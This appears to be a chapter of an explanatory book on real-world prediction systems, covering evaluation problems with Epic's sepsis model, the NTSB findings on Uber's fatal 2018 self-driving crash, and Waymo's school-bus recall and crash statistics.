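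Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that damages the body's own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for a hospice, according to Halamka and Cerrato's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

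### How the model scored patients

Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of US patients, released its sepsis model in 2018 after training it on 405,000 patient encounters. The model multiplies each input from a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes for every adult in the hospital. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

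Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. To see what this means, suppose a model gives scores of 8 and 4 to two patients who later develop sepsis, and 6, 3 and 2 to three who don't. If each patient from the first group is paired with each from the second, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. News reports often mistakenly describe the AUC as the share of patients the model gets right.

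### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to the ones US health agencies use, and counted only scores from before a patient met that definition. The model's AUC was 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
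| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of stays without sepsis. It triggered an alert for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Singh calculated that even if doctors responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case (Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

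Doctors had also spotted most of the 843 cases the model detected. Only 183 of those patients hadn't received antibiotics in good time, so the hospital would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients for each one the model might have helped. This alert burden is a problem because doctors who keep finding nothing wrong will start to ignore the alerts, including the few useful ones.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model and had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses better. It also argued that the model would probably have found those 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed" (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

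The last point is fair, since 183 people is a lot if earlier treatment could have saved some of them. The point about the threshold is weaker. Michigan Medicine chose its threshold from the range Epic suggested. That threshold already missed two thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUC, because the ranking of patients stays the same.

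Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that its customers could see the full formula (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). This access helps hospitals that have the staff to test the model, but independent researchers elsewhere did not have it.

### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Singh thought Epic's own figures were correct for the question Epic had asked. The company had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. Like the health programme that used cost as a label for illness, Epic had chosen a record that was easy to get. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

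This second choice makes late alerts look early. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon, nobody notices until 6 p.m., and a doctor then orders antibiotics. If the label puts the start of sepsis at 6 p.m., an alert at 5:30 p.m. counts as an early warning.

One of the model's inputs, whether the patient had received antibiotics, made the problem worse. A model with that input can get a high AUC by giving high scores to patients whom doctors are already treating. Researchers call this label leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome only after the prediction is no longer useful.

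Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from such late predictions. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and looked for the first sign that a clinician suspected it. They counted as a sign any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

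| Scores counted | AUC | Cases detected | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Of the patients who had alerts before doctors suspected sepsis, 5% went on to develop it. The share among all patients was about the same, so an alert at that stage did not help doctors tell who would develop sepsis.

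An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The method may partly explain this, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives a patient more chances to reach a high score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after arrival, so they had few scores before then, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days.

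Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction is harder early on, when the record contains less. To check this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the drop could therefore reflect the harder task, but whatever the cause, the hospital was getting little or no early warning.

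### When the patients change

A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has to worry about distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it meets in use. The simplest kind is a change in how common the outcome is. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, the positive predictive value is

PPV = p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

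The next table keeps the detection rate at 33% and the false positive rate at 17%, as in the 2021 test, and changes only how common sepsis is among 10,000 patients.

| Share with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
| 7% | 231 | 1,581 | 13% |
| 15% | 495 | 1,445 | 26% |

Staff at the first hospital would evaluate about 26 patients to find one case of sepsis, while staff at the third would evaluate four, so they could reasonably disagree about whether the same model was useful.

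The detection and false positive rates also change in practice. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). One plausible reason is that cancer patients can have abnormal readings for days without having sepsis. In two county emergency departments, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). TechTarget reported that a review of studies published up to August 2025 put the model's average AUC at 0.65, so Michigan's result was fairly typical.

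### Why a model learned that asthma protects people

Doctors' actions can also distort a model whose inputs include no treatments. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The goal of a US project in the mid-1990s was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

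One of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died.

Using the pattern to decide whom to admit would have been deadly. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk of death. If the hospital treats this as low risk and sends 100 of these patients home, 20 die instead of 5. The model predicted deaths under the care patients were already getting, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care.

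The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for a simpler method. The researchers decided not to try the networks on patients because, although they knew how to fix the asthma problem, they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received faster care, which would have made them look low-risk too.

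Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model, similar to the one Amsterdam would use for welfare, to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. It lowered the risk for anyone who hadn't had a certain kidney test, presumably because doctors skip the test in patients who look well. A doctor can spot such a pattern in the model's curves and delete or redraw the curve responsible. On this dataset, the readable model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, with an AUC of 0.857.

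The repair depends on someone noticing the error. The asthma error was easy to notice because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the same inspection, they could miss a misleading pattern that sounds medically reasonable.

### Predictions that make themselves true

If a hospital had used the asthma rule, the resulting deaths would have contradicted the predictions, but some harmful models look better once they are in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that offers radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate.

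Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy because they die sooner, even though their tumours respond better to it. The following invented figures illustrate the result for 100 patients of each kind.

| | Alive after six months: slow-growing | Alive after six months: fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

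Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

The reverse can also happen. If a sepsis alert prompts treatment that saves the patients with the highest scores, a model that predicts deaths will seem to get worse. Checking calibration doesn't show whether a model helps, either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. Their proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, which is seldom true of sepsis, but the warning against judging a model by its accuracy applies more widely.

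Sepsis alerts can also affect the label. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders cultures and gives antibiotics. An alert that leads a doctor to do both can therefore make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Epic replaced the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, like Rotterdam's welfare model, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients.

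In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated Epic model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold in each system so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
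|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. It also performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, an improvement on the earlier 0.47. The alerts could have inflated these results by influencing who got cultures and antibiotics, but the sepsis rate didn't rise after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

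The table also shows the effect of prevalence in real data. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false positives, but an alert there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Some of the high AUCs come from easy cases. In Dutta and colleagues' study of 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among people admitted from the emergency department, who are the patients doctors need the most help with. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and it is easy to score a patient with a sprained ankle lower than one with a failing kidney.

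The model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three other hospitals in the Boston area. Using one score per patient, as most studies do, they got an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they got an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one. The hourly results are closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

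Hospitals often mute the model for several hours after each alert to reduce the number of alerts. In the same study, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUC to 0.53. A false alarm in the morning can suppress an alert at midday, when the patient is getting worse. Engineers take a similar risk when they suppress false alarms in a self-driving car.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the revised model. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it, while more than 100 were still using the original.

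### Do the alerts save lives?

There is no good evidence that either version of Epic's model improves patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested an improvement. In it, Cull and colleagues compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%.

A change in which patients were diagnosed could explain this remarkably large effect. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who have just had a campaign about sepsis will diagnose more mild cases. Suppose 100 patients a year are diagnosed and 20 die. After the alerts arrive, doctors also diagnose 60 mildly ill patients who would have recovered anyway. Now 20 of 160 die, and the odds of death have fallen by 43% without anyone being saved. Other changes at the hospital during the same period could also have improved survival,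 so the result justifies little more than running a better study.

However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used Epic's original model.

Even the revised model may warn too late, after a good doctor would have acted. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, with a threshold that detected 82% of cases, half of the correct alerts came less than 3.4 hours before that point. The survey covered only eight cases, and reading a case description is easier than noticing the same facts on a busy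 ward, so the alerts may still be useful.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a more modest tool, avoids part of this problem. It estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours for patients who already have a suspected infection, so it isn't meant to notice them before the doctor does. In its external validation it had an AUC of 0.81, and nobody in its lowest risk group died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of the highest group (*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*). These figures show that it sorts patients well, but showing that it saves lives would require comparing patients whose doctors saw the score with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

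### What local testing can catch

The easiest check is to run a model on the hospital's own past records. This would have exposed the original model's low detection rate, and it is the only way to choose a sensible threshold. In the four-system study, the threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without this validation.

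In a silent trial, the model scores current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. Dutta and colleagues ran one for more than five months at Mass General Brigham, testing the model on live data before it could influence treatment or affect the labels used to evaluate it. They measured the AUC every week and found no decline. With the same scores and patients, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can say how well its model performs.

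Silent trials can also reveal differences between groups. In the trial by Tuttle and colleagues, the model detected 67% of sepsis cases in people over 69 but only 35% in people under 34. It wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients and 1% of the younger ones. These gaps violate equalized odds by a wide margin, though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group and only 54 younger patients had it. The hospital could use a lower threshold for young adults, but this would cause more false alarms. Detection rates for Black and white patients were much closer, at 60% and 63%.

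None of these tests can find patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never got cultures and antibiotics counts as not having sepsis. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, a fairness check against that label would miss the problem, as it would with the cost label. To find the missed cases, doctors would have to review a random sample of records, including those of untreated patients.

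After launch, monitoring can detect a sudden jump in alerts or a slow fall in accuracy. Accuracy alone can mislead, as the radiotherapy example shows, so the hospital also needs to track treatment times and deaths. The clearest test of whether alerts help would be to show them at first for a randomly chosen half of patients, much as Dane County did with its risk scores. It is better to do this at the start, because it would be hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

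The Food and Drug Administration authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, the ImmunoScore, in April 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?*. Epic's model had already been on the market for about six years. Hospitals must report how they treat sepsis under a federal quality measure called SEP-1, which encourages early treatment but doesn't measure how well their sepsis alerts work. A proposed national measure would track sepsis deaths instead. Deaths are closer to what patients care about, but a hospital could improve its figures by diagnosing more mild cases. The measure's proposed definition of sepsis makes this harder because it counts only patients with organ damage who stay on antibiotics for several days.

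## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian

Uber's self-driving test cars held back emergency braking for one second in case the hazard was a false alarm. This delay was similar to the mute that hospitals use on sepsis alerts, but much shorter. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

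The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't decide who is legally liable, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Most details here come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### From a label to the brakes

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software combined data from these sensors and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

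The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software used these classes. It gave most objects a goal based on their class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to keep moving along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction. A wrong class could therefore lead to a wrong predicted path, and the car might not slow down for an object its sensors had detected.

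### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
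| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | | Hits her at 39 mph |

The car had slowed from about 45 mph, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route. The plan to steer around Herzberg would not have worked either, because she was walking from left to right and the car would have steered into her path.

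### What went wrong in the software

The software could recognise pedestrians, but it never assigned the goal of crossing the road to those away from a crossing. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

Any distribution shift here was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from marked crossings. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for this, but it hadn't prepared its software for jaywalkers.

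The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. Herzberg walked at a fairly steady pace, but after each change the software treated her as a new object. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. When it classified her as "other", it gave her no goal and treated her as stationary, and it ignored stationary objects unless they were directly in the car's path.

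Once the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², although the car could brake at about 9 m/s². Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. The car hit Herzberg 1.2 seconds after the software detected the emergency. Without the delay, braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

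### Why better classification would not have been enough

If the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from the start and kept that classification, it might have predicted her path correctly. But a model with higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily give more stable classifications. Suppose two models each classify an object 100 times in ten seconds. The first gets 90 right and makes its ten errors in a row, so its classification changes twice. The second gets 95 right, but its five errors are scattered, so its classification changes ten times. Under Uber's rule, the more accurate model would lose the object's history five times as often.

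As in the lending example, average accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Mistaking a parked van for an unknown object is usually harmless, while mistaking a moving person for a stationary object can kill that person. A good average can also hide failures on rare cases, such as people crossing in unusual places.

A safer design would track every object's position and speed, whatever its class, and slow down if the object might end up in the car's path. Herzberg crossed the 4.1-metre-wide lane next to the car's in about 2.4 seconds, or about 1.7 metres per second. When she entered that lane, the car was 74 metres away. Projecting her movement in a straight line would have shown that she would be in front of the car when it arrived. The car could have stopped in time by braking at about 3 m/s², less than half of Uber's limit. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, it could still have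 stopped within all of Uber's limits if the brakes had responded at once.

This design could make cars brake for harmless things such as plastic bags, and sudden braking can cause crashes. Test cars in autonomous mode had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The published figures don't show how many of these followed needless braking. But slowing down early and gently does very little harm if the object turns out to be a bag. Uber's software reacted so late that only hard braking could help, and a false alarm is most dangerous when the car brakes hard.

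The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research company, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

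### The operator

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes, much as courts rely on judges to override bad risk scores. But the operator had far less time than a judge. She got no warning when the software suppressed the brakes, and the first alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she hadn't. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

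The operator was breaking Uber's rules, but this kind of failure was foreseeable. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely goes wrong, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make over less than a year caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it knew about the problem.

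### How the NTSB divided responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

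The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department provided weak oversight. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require these applications, and that companies have to submit safety assessments to the federal regulator.

I think the NTSB's one-sentence statement of the probable cause puts too much weight on the operator. She was the last of several protections, and Uber had removed or weakened the others. But the report's findings are much more critical of Uber than that statement is.

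Prosecutors did not charge Uber (Streetsblog, *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash*, 2019), but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point on the road.

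Uber simulated the crash with the new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Another developer has since acquired the self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

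### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its system is different from Uber's and much more mature, but it has also had trouble predicting what others on the road will do. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for these buses and then drove on too early.

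Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had a feature that moved cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had worked with the software's predictions of what others on the road intended to do, but an update changed those predictions and made the combination dangerous. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

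In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. This time the software had stopped correctly and asked for help, so correcting its predictions would not have prevented the worker's mistake.

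On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The number of incidents doesn't prove that the update failed, because the count covers many more months of driving after the update than before it. A rate per school bus encountered would be more informative. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

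Another investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Investigators haven't yet said whether the car should have slowed down sooner.

### How safe driverless taxis are now

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's results were less favourable in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

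Waymo says that over 271 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). This implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. The reduction depends on how Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done on the same roads, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, advises caution about the method. In Los Angeles, the number of Waymo crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026)).

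There is much less evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Crash rates also don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so a company can have an excellent crash record and still need to fix a dangerous fault.
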